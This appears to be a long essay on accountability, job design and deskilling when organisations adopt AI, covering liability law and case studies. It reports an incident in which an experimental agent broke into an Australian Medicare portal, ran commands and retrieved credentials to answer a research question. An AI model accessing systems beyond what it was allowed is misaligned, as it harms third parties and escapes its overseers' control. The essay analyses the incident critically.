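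A person may be accountable for decisions without having control over them, like the clerk who signs all of a day's decisions, or may have control without being accountable. Somebody with control can cause both problems at once by shifting accountability to somebody who lacks control, as when a manager sets an impossible workload and makes the clerk sign for the results.

Giving someone control without making them answer for the results can be expensive, even if everyone behaves reasonably. Suppose a fault makes the office's machine wrongly refuse 20 burst-pipe claims a day, costing the office £4,000 a day. Only the supplier can repair the fault, which would cost it £30,000. The savings would cover the repair in eight days, but they would go to the office, so the supplier has little reason to hurry unless it fears losing the customer. If the contract made the supplier pay half the cost of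 such errors, the repair would save it £2,000 a day and it would recover the £30,000 in 15 days.

Who should answer for the results depends on how far a system acts by itself and changes as it learns, which the theory calls autonomous adaptivity. The table summarizes the theory's three levels. Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts during training. People are accountable only if they actually have the control listed for them in the table.

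| | Low: a simple program, or a model with few parameters | Medium: a large model, frozen after training | High: a deep neural network that keeps learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over outcomes | Users, if they understand the system and make the final decision | Users in part at best; developers in part, by setting conditions of use | Users have none; developers in part, through testing, monitoring and operating envelopes |
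| Accountability for outcomes | Users | Developers | Developers |
| Control over how the system functions | Developers | Developers | Developers, in part |
| Accountability for how it functions | Developers | Developers | Developers if they can have enough control, otherwise their senior management |
| What senior managers answer for | Giving users and developers enough authority | Supporting developers, and preventing users from misusing the control they still have | Monitoring and feedback, so that both organisations keep learning |

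If the claims office uses a program that only lists the relevant policy clauses, the clerk decides the claim and answers for it. If a large frozen model decides, the developer answers for wrong decisions. But if senior management pushed the developers to build a system they can barely understand, without adequate testing, the executives who demanded it answer for it, because the developers can't fairly be held accountable.

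The theory consists of six propositions:

1. When control and accountability match, users and developers have both the means and the motive to prevent harm, which reduces risk.
2. A match is more likely if people consider early, and together, how autonomous and adaptive the system will be and how this affects everyone's control and accountability.
3. A match is more likely under decentralised governance, in which the parties share decisions under rules they have agreed, instead of leaving them to the managers of one central firm.
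4. A match is more likely if the parties negotiate for joint gains than if each tries to get the most control for the least accountability.
5. The parties are more likely to negotiate for joint gains if they share information extensively and try to see the matter from one another's side.
6. They are also more likely to do so, even when some are much more powerful than others, if they all accept accountability for reducing risk as a shared norm.

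In one of the theory's examples, a company was developing an AI hiring tool, and its data scientists needed performance assessments that managers and employees hesitated to supply. The human resources team told the scientists about the legal and ethical limits on the data and told everyone else about the tool's benefits. It then introduced a single standard for assessments across the company. In another example, researchers and a public health agency designing a Covid-19 contact-tracing tool chose a much simpler model that everyone involved could understand over a slightly more accurate one.

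In their new theory, Grote and colleagues keep the old principle that accountability should go with control, but change how organisations meet it. Earlier designers mostly tried to give users enough control to justify holding them accountable. Grote and colleagues also let accountability move to whoever still has some control, and they expect the parties to renegotiate the arrangement as they learn how the system behaves.

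### Weak points in the theory

Nobody has tested the theory's propositions yet. The theory draws on case studies that other researchers carried out for other purposes. These studies can illustrate the theory but can't show that matching control with accountability reduces harm. A fair test would compare the number of incidents in similar projects where control and accountability are well matched and where they are poorly matched.

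The three levels also combine whether a system is still learning with how well people can predict and influence it, though these can vary separately. The levels put a frozen model in the middle column, but if it works as an agent over hundreds of steps, its developers may be no better at predicting it than if it were still learning. A designer should therefore choose the column by how well people can predict and influence the system, whether or not it is still learning. Freezing also has a drawback. *Shaping the development and use of Artificial Intelligence* points out that in acute medical care, a system that kept learning might make better decisions and save lives.

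A more controllable system can likewise be less accurate. If the claims office replaced its machine, which is right 95 percent of the time, with one that clerks could follow but that was right only 93 percent, 20 more claimants a day would get the wrong decision. The theory makes it easier to see who would answer for those 20 decisions, but it provides no way to judge whether the clearer accountability justifies the additional errors.

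The reliance on negotiation seems to me the biggest weakness in the theory as a guide for ordinary firms.

The theory assumes that powerful parties will give up some control once they see that everyone gains, but one of its own examples is Uber, which refuses to disclose the algorithms that match and rate its drivers. An insurer with 50 clerks may have to accept a large supplier's standard contract. Claimants have even less influence, since the theory covers people affected by AI decisions only indirectly.

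Matching control and accountability also does little to address compensation. An organisation could match them perfectly and discipline the right manager, yet still leave the family with the burst pipe uncompensated. Grote and colleagues do separate three kinds of accountability that future research might assign to different parties: giving an account of one's actions, carrying out the duties of one's role, and being legally liable. They suggest that AI systems might eventually take on the first two while people remain liable.

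### What the law provides in December 2026

Liability law is mainly about compensation, and it partly departs from the principle that people answer only for what they control. Under strict liability, a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product however careful it was. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive will soon clearly extend this rule to AI. It covers products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, also the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

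Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that the directive treats software as a product however the supplier delivers it, and AI providers as manufacturers. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if it fails to do so, which helps claimants who can't examine how the system works.

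The directive still links liability to control. According to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), courts judging whether a product is defective will consider its ability to keep learning after the sale. A manufacturer also can't escape liability by arguing that a defect appeared later if the defect came from software or updates it controls. In Matthias's terms, a company that sells a machine that keeps learning is liable for some of the harm caused by what the machine learns.

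But the directive would do little for the claims office's customers. Only individuals can seek compensation under it, and only for harm such as injury, damaged property or lost personal data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for their financial losses. A family whose claim the machine wrongly refuses would have to rely on its contract with the insurer, and the insurer, as a company, would have to rely on its contract with the software supplier.

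Countries are also changing their liability rules at different speeds. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) says Germany is well advanced and Spain is at an early stage, and expects the old and new rules to operate side by side for about ten years. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had not published a draft law by 4 December. In Britain, the Law Commission has proposed a similar change, but its consultation runs until January 2027.

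Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework* describes an Italian decree, in force since 30 September 2026, that lets people harmed by AI sue the liability insurer directly and presumes causation unless the defendant rebuts it. The decree also makes it a crime to omit mandatory safeguards or human oversight from a high-risk system if the omission endangers life or safety. In California, a law in force since January 2026 stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously.

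In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had given a bereaved passenger wrong information about discounted fares, and the tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him. The case involved a small sum and a chatbot that only gave information, so it leaves open harder questions about agents, such as who pays when an agent harms somebody who never dealt with the company using it.

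The EU proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but later withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such rules after recent incidents with agents, including harm during testing, before a product is on sale. In October, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that members of the European Parliament were split over bringing the rules back.

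### The Medicare breach

One such incident happened in Australia in June 2026. OpenAI had given an experimental agent a research question about government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. The agent could not find the answer in public sources, so it broke into a portal that holds statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that the agent ran commands on the portal and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached any patient's records. The model was for internal use only and lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

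Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents that a minister released to parliament.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal, which the agency Services Australia runs |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach during a review of past training and evaluation runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia keeps for tips from the public |
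| 11 September | The agency's security staff first see the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability |
| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office |

OpenAI had most of the control because it chose the task, the safeguards and the agent's internet access, and could have restricted that access at any time. But its control was incomplete, because it did not foresee the break-in and took 54 days to discover it. Services Australia controlled the security of its portal, but it didn't know about the weakness or notice the intruder. No user was involved, so nobody could blame one.

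Accountability was much weaker. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that they could choose whether to tell the government. OpenAI apologised, and one of its executives answered questions at a parliamentary inquiry. But according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. OpenAI therefore faced no legal penalty. Its explanation also changed. In its September email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, but its later statement listed credentials among what the agent had retrieved.

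In the theory's terms, this was mainly control without accountability. Under the second proposition, OpenAI should have considered before the test who could still control such an agent, and named someone to answer for it. Since the developers could not predict what the agent would do, that person should have been a senior executive with the power to deny the agent internet access. OpenAI has since added network restrictions and monitoring.

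Negotiation could not have solved the whole problem, because Services Australia had no contract with OpenAI and did not know about the test. When an agent can reach anyone's computer, it may harm too many people for them all to negotiate, and only a law can give them a forum. The EU's new directive would not have provided a forum in this case, because OpenAI had not put the model on the market and the review found no harm to an individual.

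The Australian government plans to create that forum through a law in 2027. It wants a regulator that can penalise AI companies, and it has accepted a recommendation to consider compulsory reporting of incidents within a set time. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) adds that officials will explore legal protections for companies that report promptly, since fear of punishment may discourage reporting.

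A duty to monitor agents while they run would have mattered more than a reporting deadline, because most of the delay came before anyone at OpenAI noticed the breach. If OpenAI had been required to report within three days of recording the breach, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days sooner than it did but still 57 days after the break-in.

Officials are also considering a criminal offence for a company whose AI model causes harm the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent. This fits the old principle well, because a company can't control everything its agent does, but it can control which precautions it takes, and it would be held responsible for those. Services Australia should answer for its own part, including the security of the portal and an inbox that went unread for a day and a half.

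### An accountability table for the claims office

The office can write down who answers for what before it starts using a machine. The office should involve the clerks and the supplier in writing this, because they know things about the work and the software that the managers don't.

1. **List outcomes instead of tasks.** "Reviews refusals" describes a duty, while "a family is wrongly refused" describes something that somebody may have to explain.
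2. **Record who can control each outcome.** For each person, ask whether she can understand what is happening, predict it and change it in the time she has. A clerk with 29 seconds for each file fails this test.
3. **Name one person to explain the outcome, and the forum.** The forum might be the claimant, the board or an ombudsman who rules on complaints against insurers. A department's name is too vague, because everyone in it can assume that somebody else will answer.
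4. **Decide separately who pays.** The person who explains a mistake will seldom be the one who compensates the claimant.
5. **Correct the mismatches.** Where someone answers without control, give her the time, information and authority she lacks, or make someone else accountable. Where someone has control and answers to nobody, name a forum.
6. **Put the supplier's part in the contract.** This should cover records of decisions, notice of updates, deadlines for reporting faults and a share of the cost of errors.
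7. **Try it on an old mistake.** Pick a wrong refusal from last year and ask the named person to explain it within a day. If she can't get the records, the table is wrong or the office has to give her access.

The finished table might contain entries like these.

| Outcome | Who can change it | Who explains it, and to whom | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk wrongly refuses a fire claim | The clerk, who has 15 minutes and the whole file | The clerk, to the claimant | The insurer |
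| The machine wrongly refuses a burst-pipe claim | The claims manager, who sets its limits and the sample checks | The claims manager, to the claimant and the ombudsman | The insurer |
| An update causes a run of wrong refusals | The supplier's head of engineering, who tests and releases updates | The head of engineering, to the claims manager | The insurer, which recovers half from the supplier |
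| The machine keeps running after a clerk reports a fault | The operations director, who can stop it | The operations director, to the board | The insurer |
| The machine enters another organisation's computers | The supplier's chief executive, who decides what access it has | The chief executive, to that organisation and the regulator | The supplier, unless the office gave the machine the access |

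## Designing the jobs and skills that remain for people

An accountability table can show which clerk is responsible for a refused fire claim, but not whether the rest of her working day is tolerable or whether she will still know enough about fires in two years to judge a claim. Both depend on how the office designs her job.

### What makes a job good

In Karasek's model, demands strain people mainly when they have little control over their work, so a designer who looks only at demands can misjudge a job. A clerk with a long queue of claims may cope well if she can choose which to take next and when to ask a colleague for help. If a machine halves the queue and also fixes the order and pace, she faces lower demands but has less control, and may feel no better.

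Parker and Grote use a longer list, drawn from several theories of work design. The first four groups in the table are resources, which help people reach their goals, cope with demands or learn. The examples come from the invented claims office.

| Group | What it covers | A clerk has it when |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and control | Influence over decisions, methods and timing, and over where and when to work | She can pause a run of doubtful refusals |
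| Skill variety and use | Varied and challenging work, whole tasks, work that feels worthwhile | She follows a flood claim from the first call to the payment |
| Feedback | Clear expectations, news of results, chances to practise | She hears which of her refusals the ombudsman reversed |
| Social contact | Contact with other people and support from colleagues | She can discuss a hard case with the next desk |
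| Demands | Workload, emotional strain, close monitoring | She has fewer of these than she can cope with |

A 1986 study that Parker and Grote cite found that introducing CT scanners affected jobs differently at two hospitals. In one, the technicians who ran the scanners gained influence, while in the other the radiologists kept the central role.

Taking away easy work can make a job harder. Suppose a clerk takes 40 calls a day, eight of them distressing. A machine then takes over the ordinary calls, and she handles 20 long calls a day from people who have lost a home or a livelihood. A manager would see that her calls had fallen by half, but she now takes two and a half times as many distressing ones.

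### Good jobs as a means and as an end

Researchers in this tradition have often defended good jobs by their results, such as better performance and lower turnover. That argument weakens as output depends less on people. Suppose a better job raises the clerks' accuracy by two percentage points. When they decide all 1,000 claims, they make 20 more correct decisions a day, worth £4,000 at £200 an error. When they decide only the 50 claims that the machine flags, they make one more, worth £200. Each remaining clerk benefits from the better job as much as before, but an office that cared only about output would spend far less on it.

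The other defence treats a good job as an end in itself. Employers already accept some duties on this basis. A factory has to put a guard on a press even if the guard doesn't raise output, because the operator could lose a hand. If jobs with heavy demands and little control harm people, similar reasoning applies to them, however well the machines perform. This reasoning protects people who have jobs, but a duty to create jobs would need a separate argument about what people lose without work.

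Part of a good job is feeling that the work is worthwhile, so an office cannot provide one by giving people tasks that only seem to matter. A clerk who knows that a more accurate machine has already decided every claim on her desk may enjoy working through them, but she can hardly believe that the claimants depend on her. Designers who value good jobs for their own sake therefore still need to find tasks in which a person's work changes something.

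### The loan consultants

A German banking group gave its central decision to a machine and left people with the work around that decision. For *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?*, Strich, Mayer and Fiedler (2021) interviewed 39 of the group's loan consultants, 14 of its managers and 11 people at the software supplier.

Consultants previously used a program whose recommendations they could change or ignore. The version launched in 2017, which the study calls CleverLoan, decides by itself on private loans of up to $100,000. A consultant enters the customer's details, and within minutes the program approves or refuses the loan and sets the terms. The consultant has to give the customer the result and can't change it.

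The bank made the change because online competitors were faster, qualified consultants were scarce, and managers blamed high default rates on consultants' inconsistent judgement. Strich and colleagues report that decisions became immediate, defaults fell and profitability rose, though they give no figures. The case is therefore close to one in which the machine is the better judge.

Experienced consultants no longer made the decision that had defined their profession. Some had compared their standing to a mayor's or a pastor's, and had felt that they made it possible for families to get a house. Most now felt like data entry assistants. They also lost status, because the bank moved people from reception and the front desk into the same job after a short training course.

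Those newcomers became consultants without the long training that the job used to require, and some liked that they could no longer make a wrong lending decision. The experienced staff had the same job description and did the same tasks, but because the two groups had started from different positions, the change looked like a promotion for the newcomers and a demotion for the experienced staff.

Both groups found ways to protect or strengthen their idea of themselves as professionals.

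| Group | Response | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced | Advising earlier | Used the program's alerts to contact customers before they ran short of money |
| Experienced | Offering more | Turned the conversation to pensions, savings and insurance |
| Experienced | Manipulating data | Changed an entry to get a different decision |
| Experienced | Setting themselves apart | Stressed that they could handle complex needs and newcomers couldn't |
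| New | Passing on responsibility | Showed the customer the refusal and ended the discussion |
| New | Using the illustrations | Explained the decision from the program's own guide |
| New | Asking in private | Put questions to the supplier by chat, out of colleagues' hearing |

One consultant described changing a customer's time in Germany from one year to two on a loan application, because the program did not necessarily verify it. The supplier watched for such patterns and tolerated some, but acted when a branch did it often. Falsifying an application is wrong and may lead to bad loans, but it was also the only way left for a consultant to act on what she knew about a customer, because the program had no field for additional information.

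The interviews record how people felt at one time in one company, and Strich and colleagues did not measure health or stress. German labour law often prevents employers from dismissing people or cutting their pay when technology takes over their tasks. In a country without that protection, the experienced consultants might have lost their jobs or some of their pay, as well as status.

### The jobs the bank didn't design

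Strich and colleagues do not mention the bank comparing this job with any alternative. The bank decided what the program would do and left the rest to people, an approach called leftover allocation. Several other designs were possible, and some would have kept the program's better decisions.

One option is to send people the unclear cases. The Berlin research institute HIIG describes a lending process with a traffic-light system, in which green means approval, red means refusal and yellow sends the application to a human risk analyst. This keeps some judgement in the analysts' job. Front-desk staff advise applicants and help them avoid mistakes, but have no power over the clear cases. As with the claims office's flagged claims, the bank would have to test whether people do better than the program on the yellow cases.

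Another option is to let consultants add facts but not overrule the decision. A consultant who knows that a customer starts a better-paid job next month could enter this with evidence, and the program would decide again. She would regain some influence and have less reason to lie about how long a customer has lived in Germany. The bank would also learn which facts its form leaves out. Because this design relies on consultants' local knowledge, it would still make sense if the program were better than they are at every part of lending.

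The bank could also have explained the program to its staff. European law required lending rules that people could understand and verify. A few people at the supplier understood the rules, but the supplier shared them with nobody at the bank. The consultants were therefore ignorant because of a decision, and the limits of the technology had little to do with it. Explaining the rules would have made refusals easier to justify, but it would also have made the program easier to cheat.

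Strich and colleagues recommend giving experienced staff broader jobs that cover a customer's finances as a whole, and having them train and supervise newcomers. Consultants had already started to broaden their work on their own, with the program suggesting products to sell. This broader job is vulnerable as a career, because a program that suggests the right savings plan may soon explain it too. Training newcomers has a purpose only if the bank wants them to understand lending, and its short course suggests it had decided they didn't need to.

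### When an algorithm is the manager

CleverLoan took over a decision about customers, but other systems make decisions about staff, a practice known as algorithmic management. *Algorithms as work designers* (Parent-Rocheleau and Parker, 2021) reviewed research on this practice and identified six functions: monitoring people, setting their goals, rating their performance, scheduling their work, calculating their pay and ending their employment.

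Algorithmic management has spread well beyond delivery riders and the Uber drivers Mortimore describes. CEPS's *Algorithmic management isn’t the problem* (2025) reports a European Commission survey in which one in four EU workers had their schedules allocated automatically, and one in five their tasks.

The studies that Parent-Rocheleau and Parker reviewed found more harm than benefit from algorithmic management, which they linked to less autonomy, lower trust and job satisfaction, and a feeling of unfairness. The review also describes how monitoring can narrow a job, because people attend to what the system records and neglect the rest. Some researchers call this "working for data". In the invented claims office, a clerk rated on calls per hour has a reason to cut off a caller who is about to mention that the pipe had been leaking since March. The monitoring would then make her job worse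 and deprive the claims machine of a fact it needs.

Most of this evidence comes from gig work, where people take short jobs through a platform and often have little bargaining power, so the harm may be smaller in offices with permanent contracts. Parent-Rocheleau and Parker expect the outcome to depend on whether people can see how the system works, whether it treats them fairly and whether they can influence it.

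Scheduling programs usually minimize the cost of covering the expected work. CEPS proposes that they also account for which tasks people like, what they want to learn, whom they prefer to work with and how much rest they need. CEPS points out that this would be technically routine, because mathematicians have long had methods for balancing several goals.

The proposal would probably make many jobs more pleasant, but satisfying workers' preferences doesn't give them control. If the program gives a clerk the shifts she asked for and a manager later lowers the weight on preferences, she loses those shifts without having a say. CEPS therefore also wants workers to take part in building these systems, with their own technical experts if necessary. A German law of 2021 already gives works councils the right to bring in such experts. In the claims office, this could mean that nobody changes the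 weights without the clerks' agreement.

### How much accuracy people would give up

In 1973 the economist Herbert Simon asked whether organisations should give up some efficiency to make work rewarding. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026) tested how people would make that trade when an AI could do the work instead.

In the study, 800 people played a manager who assigns special projects. For each project, participants saw how accurate the human worker and the AI would be, and how much the worker would enjoy the project compared with her usual task, on a scale from −100 to 100. They then assigned the project to either the worker or the AI. The worker's accuracy ranged from 35 percentage points below the AI's to 35 points above it.

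Collins and colleagues used the choices to estimate how strongly accuracy and enjoyment each affected the chance of assigning the project to the person. Dividing the effect of accuracy by the effect of enjoyment gives the number of enjoyment points that offset one point of accuracy. One group of 200 people was not told how important the project was. A separate group of 600 saw each project labelled as low, medium or high stakes.

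The last column applies the rates to the claims office, where the machine decides 95 percent of claims correctly and the clerks 92 percent.

| Stakes | Enjoyment points per point of accuracy | 95% confidence interval | Needed to offset a 3-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not stated | 3.46 | 3.11 to 3.87 | 10 |
| Low | 2.96 | 2.77 to 3.16 | 9 |
| Medium | 4.03 | 3.78 to 4.30 | 12 |
| High | 6.11 | 5.66 to 6.61 | 18 |

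People cared more about sparing a worker an unpleasant task than about giving her a pleasant one. When no stakes were stated, 3.0 points of enjoyment offset one point of accuracy if the project was less pleasant than her usual work, compared with 4.1 points if it was more pleasant. At low stakes, this difference was too small to be reliable.

Collins and colleagues gave the same choices to 21 language models, since managers may ask a model for advice or let it assign the work. Like people, most models gave up some accuracy for enjoyment, but they responded far more strongly to the stakes. At low stakes, 17 of the 21 gave enjoyment more weight than people did, but at high stakes 19 gave it less, and five never let it outweigh accuracy. Between low and high stakes, the exchange rate between accuracy and enjoyment rose by about 3 points for people and by a median of 18 points for the models.

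A manager who described every claim to such a model as high stakes could take away the work the clerks like without deciding to. The models also differed from one another, and six even gave more weight to adding pleasure than to avoiding displeasure. Replacing one model with another could therefore change people's jobs.

The experiment is good evidence that many people care about more than accuracy. It is much weaker evidence of what a manager would do. The participants were Americans recruited online, and their choices affected no real workers. Each project went to a different imaginary worker, so participants didn't have to consider whether a worker would quit or want higher pay. Real managers also seldom know in advance how much someone will enjoy a task.

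The experiment also left out the people harmed by errors. In the claims office, a three-point gap in accuracy means 30 more wrong decisions a day, which cost £6,000 excluding the rare, very expensive ones. A participant who would give up three points to make a clerk happier might hesitate if told that 30 families would receive wrong decisions. The exchange rates also depend on the enjoyment scale, and nobody knows what ten points on it would feel like over a working week. Collins and colleagues say they are not recommending how to make the trade, and a manager who used 3.46 as a formula would be misusing their work.

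### How skills fade

An office may want people both to enjoy their work and to take over when the machine fails. A well-designed job can serve both purposes, but only if the person still has the skill to take over. As Bainbridge argued, people lose that skill when they stop doing the work themselves. Parker and Grote report good evidence of this in aviation, where pilots of highly automated aircraft become worse at flying by hand.

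A study of colonoscopies drew wide attention in 2025 because it suggested that cognitive skills could decline within months. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI to spot growths at the end of 2021. Whether the AI was on depended on the date of the examination, so doctors still did some examinations without it. The study compared unaided examinations from the three months before AI was introduced with those from the three months after, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each centre, when doctors were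 getting used to the system.

The detection rate fell 6 percentage points, from 28.4 percent of 795 examinations to 22.4 percent of 648. The confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

Other explanations are possible. The patients in the second period were slightly younger and more often male. Adjusting for age and sex didn't remove the effect, but the two groups may have differed in ways nobody recorded. Sánchez adds that the season or another trend over time could have contributed. Sánchez also found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 6 per 100 examinations. In a later reply to letters, three of the researchers described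 their study as a source of hypotheses and called for trials to test whether the effect is real.

After they began using AI, the doctors in the study still did nearly half of the examinations without it. If that much practice didn't preserve their performance, they are unlikely to have simply forgotten how to find adenomas. They may have grown used to waiting for the AI's markings and searched less actively. This would fit an earlier eye-tracking experiment, in which doctors' eyes moved less when AI marked growths for them.

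A Norwegian trial supports the idea of a temporary effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted examinations that found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

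| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The experienced doctors did not improve significantly with the AI or get significantly worse afterwards. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any effect might therefore fade once doctors stop using AI.

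The trial doesn't rule out a real loss of skill, though. Its margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one. Because it counted only larger growths, it could also have missed a decline in finding small ones. Even a temporary loss would be serious in an emergency, because when a machine fails without warning, the people who take over were relying on it a minute earlier and must treat the patient before their skills recover.

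Deskilling also makes it harder to compare people with machines. The Polish researchers noted that doctors in the no-AI arm of a trial may perform worse than usual because they use AI on other days, which would make AI look more helpful than it is. The claims office should therefore keep the results of its first test of unaided clerks to compare with later results.

### How beginners learn

A new clerk may never acquire the skill that an experienced clerk could lose. The less experienced Norwegian doctors did better with AI. After the AI was removed, they found growths in 36.3 percent of examinations, compared with 31.9 percent at the start, but the difference disappeared when the researchers allowed for changes in the patients and other factors. The AI seems to have helped them perform better without teaching them much. Three of the seven doctors did only 14 to 25 examinations in the last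 phase, so the trial could easily have missed a modest lasting benefit or loss.

Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures than those who had trained conventionally. But the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors, so one talented trainee could account for the difference.

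The newcomers at the bank are a clearer warning. They could do the job almost at once, yet some had trouble explaining why a loan was refused and were afraid to ask colleagues for help. The program let them work without learning how lending decisions are made. Strich and colleagues worry that such staff can't question the program's decisions, so its errors could go unnoticed. An experienced consultant predicted that the new colleagues would be helpless if the system went offline. The consultant had an interest in believing this, but if the prediction is right, each retirement of an experienced consultant will leave the bank with fewer people who can work without the program.

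Designers can sometimes change who learns without changing the machine. Parker and Grote describe a hospital where surgeons began operating with a robot and the nurses were left to lay out instruments and clean up. A frustrated trainee surgeon asked a senior nurse to take over as assistant at the patient's side. She became very good at it, and this unplanned change expanded her role and eventually let the trainee sit beside the surgeon and learn more.

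The equivalent in the claims office would be for a new clerk to decide each practice claim before seeing the machine's answer, then compare the two and ask why they differ. This takes longer than reading the answer first, so a manager who measures only the number of claims settled will tend to drop it.

### Paying for practice or planning without it

An organisation that relies on people as its fallback should either keep them practised and accept the expense, or replace them with a fallback that needs no human expertise. It is dangerous to name people in the emergency plan without giving them anything to practise on.

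Aviation has mostly relied on practice to maintain skills. According to Parker and Grote, regulators have recommended steps such as requiring pilots to fly by hand for a certain amount of time and to train regularly in simulators. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, recommend that hospitals similarly schedule periods of routine work or simulation with the AI off. They see some skill loss as a harmless shift of attention to other tasks, provided that hospitals preserve the skills they would need if the AI failed. They suggest measuring performance with and without AI separately, so that good results in one don't mask a decline in the other.

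Doctors who practise without AI on real patients may miss some adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. At that rate, doctors would find adenomas in about eight fewer patients for every 100 examinations they did without AI. Experienced doctors like the Norwegian ones, who gained nothing from the AI, could practise without it and find just as many, but the hospital would then have to justify buying the system for them.

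The case for removing human intervention is strongest where people can no longer understand or influence the system. Parker and Grote cite researchers who favour full automation for some very complex systems. They also cite a 2019 experiment in which a design that gave people no chance to intervene was safer than two that gave them the final say. One experiment can't show that the same is true of other systems, and an organisation that automates fully has to make the machine's own failures safe.

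Suppose the invented office keeps ten clerks in practice by having each decide eight randomly chosen claims a day without seeing the machine's answer. This would take 20 hours of staff time a day and cost £600. At past rates, the clerks would disagree with the machine on about ten claims, and re-examining those would cost another £75. The total would be £675 a day, or nearly £170,000 over 250 working days. If the machine stopped, the ten clerks could decide 320 of the day's 1,000 claims, provided someone else answered the telephones.

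Without practised clerks, the office could hold all claims until the machine was working again and pay a fixed advance of £500 to anyone whose home was uninhabitable. If 20 people a day asked for the advance, and the office never recovered the money from four who weren't entitled to it, an outage would cost £2,000 a day plus the cost of delays. Leaving delays aside, practised clerks would be cheaper only if the machine were out of action for more than 80 days a year. If a failure lasted weeks, a second supplier's machine would be more useful than either clerks or advances, provided the office regularly tested it on current claims.

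Outages alone are therefore a poor reason for this office to keep its clerks in practice. A better reason is that the machine may make errors while it is running, and a fixed advance does nothing to detect them. The clerks' 80 practice claims also serve as a random check on the machine, so the practice brings some benefit every day, not only in an emergency. It also improves the clerks' jobs, because the work is varied, comparing their decisions with the machine's gives them prompt feedback, and a disagreement can change what a family receives.

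Hospitals have less freedom to let doctors lose the skills that AI can replace. A hospital can postpone a colonoscopy until the AI is working again, but if the AI fails partway through the procedure, the doctor has to finish without it. She needs practice working without AI even if the hospital postpones every other patient during an outage.

An organisation that relies on people to work without the machine in an emergency should regularly test them without it and decide beforehand what score is good enough. If they score below that, the organisation can give them more practice or remove them from the emergency plan.

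## Organising teams of AI agents

As the claims office gives more of its work to machines, it may end up with several AI agents. One could read the policy, another value the damage, a third look for fraud and a fourth write to the claimant. The office then has to decide how the agents divide the work, what each can see and which of them may stop a payment. Trist and Bamforth asked similar questions about coal miners, but the principles that followed were written for groups of people.

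### Coordination and motivation

The fillers on the conventional longwall left coal behind partly because they were not paid to clear it, and partly because managers had divided a continuous process and the fillers' job ended at the division. AI agents earn no wages, so they would not share the motivation problem that pay created. But any group that divides its work could have the coordination problem. Most of the socio-technical principles are based on both motivation and coordination.

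| Principle | Coordination reason, which might apply to agents | Reason written for people |
|---|---|---|
| Control at source | Fewer delays and lost facts | Influence over one's work reduces strain |
| Minimal critical specification | Designers cannot foresee every case | People value choosing how they work |
| Whole tasks, many skills | Members can cover for one another | Varied work is more rewarding |
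| Boundary location | Facts go missing at handovers | Groups with separate pay look after themselves |
| Information and power | Whoever acts needs facts and authority | It is unfair to blame people for what they can't change |
| Participation | Those who do the work know it best | People are more committed to a plan they helped to make |
| Design and human values | None | People need decent jobs |

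The right-hand column drops out only if agents have no welfare of their own, which the rest of this section assumes.

Researchers disagree about where the principles for organising agents should come from. *AI & Humans* (Schneier on Security, 2026) predicts that some techniques for managing people will also work on agents, because developers design and train AI with people as the model. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison et al., 2025) is more cautious, noting that an employee's incentives depend on a contract and on how visible the work is, while an agent's come from a reward function that someone specified. Agents may also drift from their assigned roles during long exchanges.

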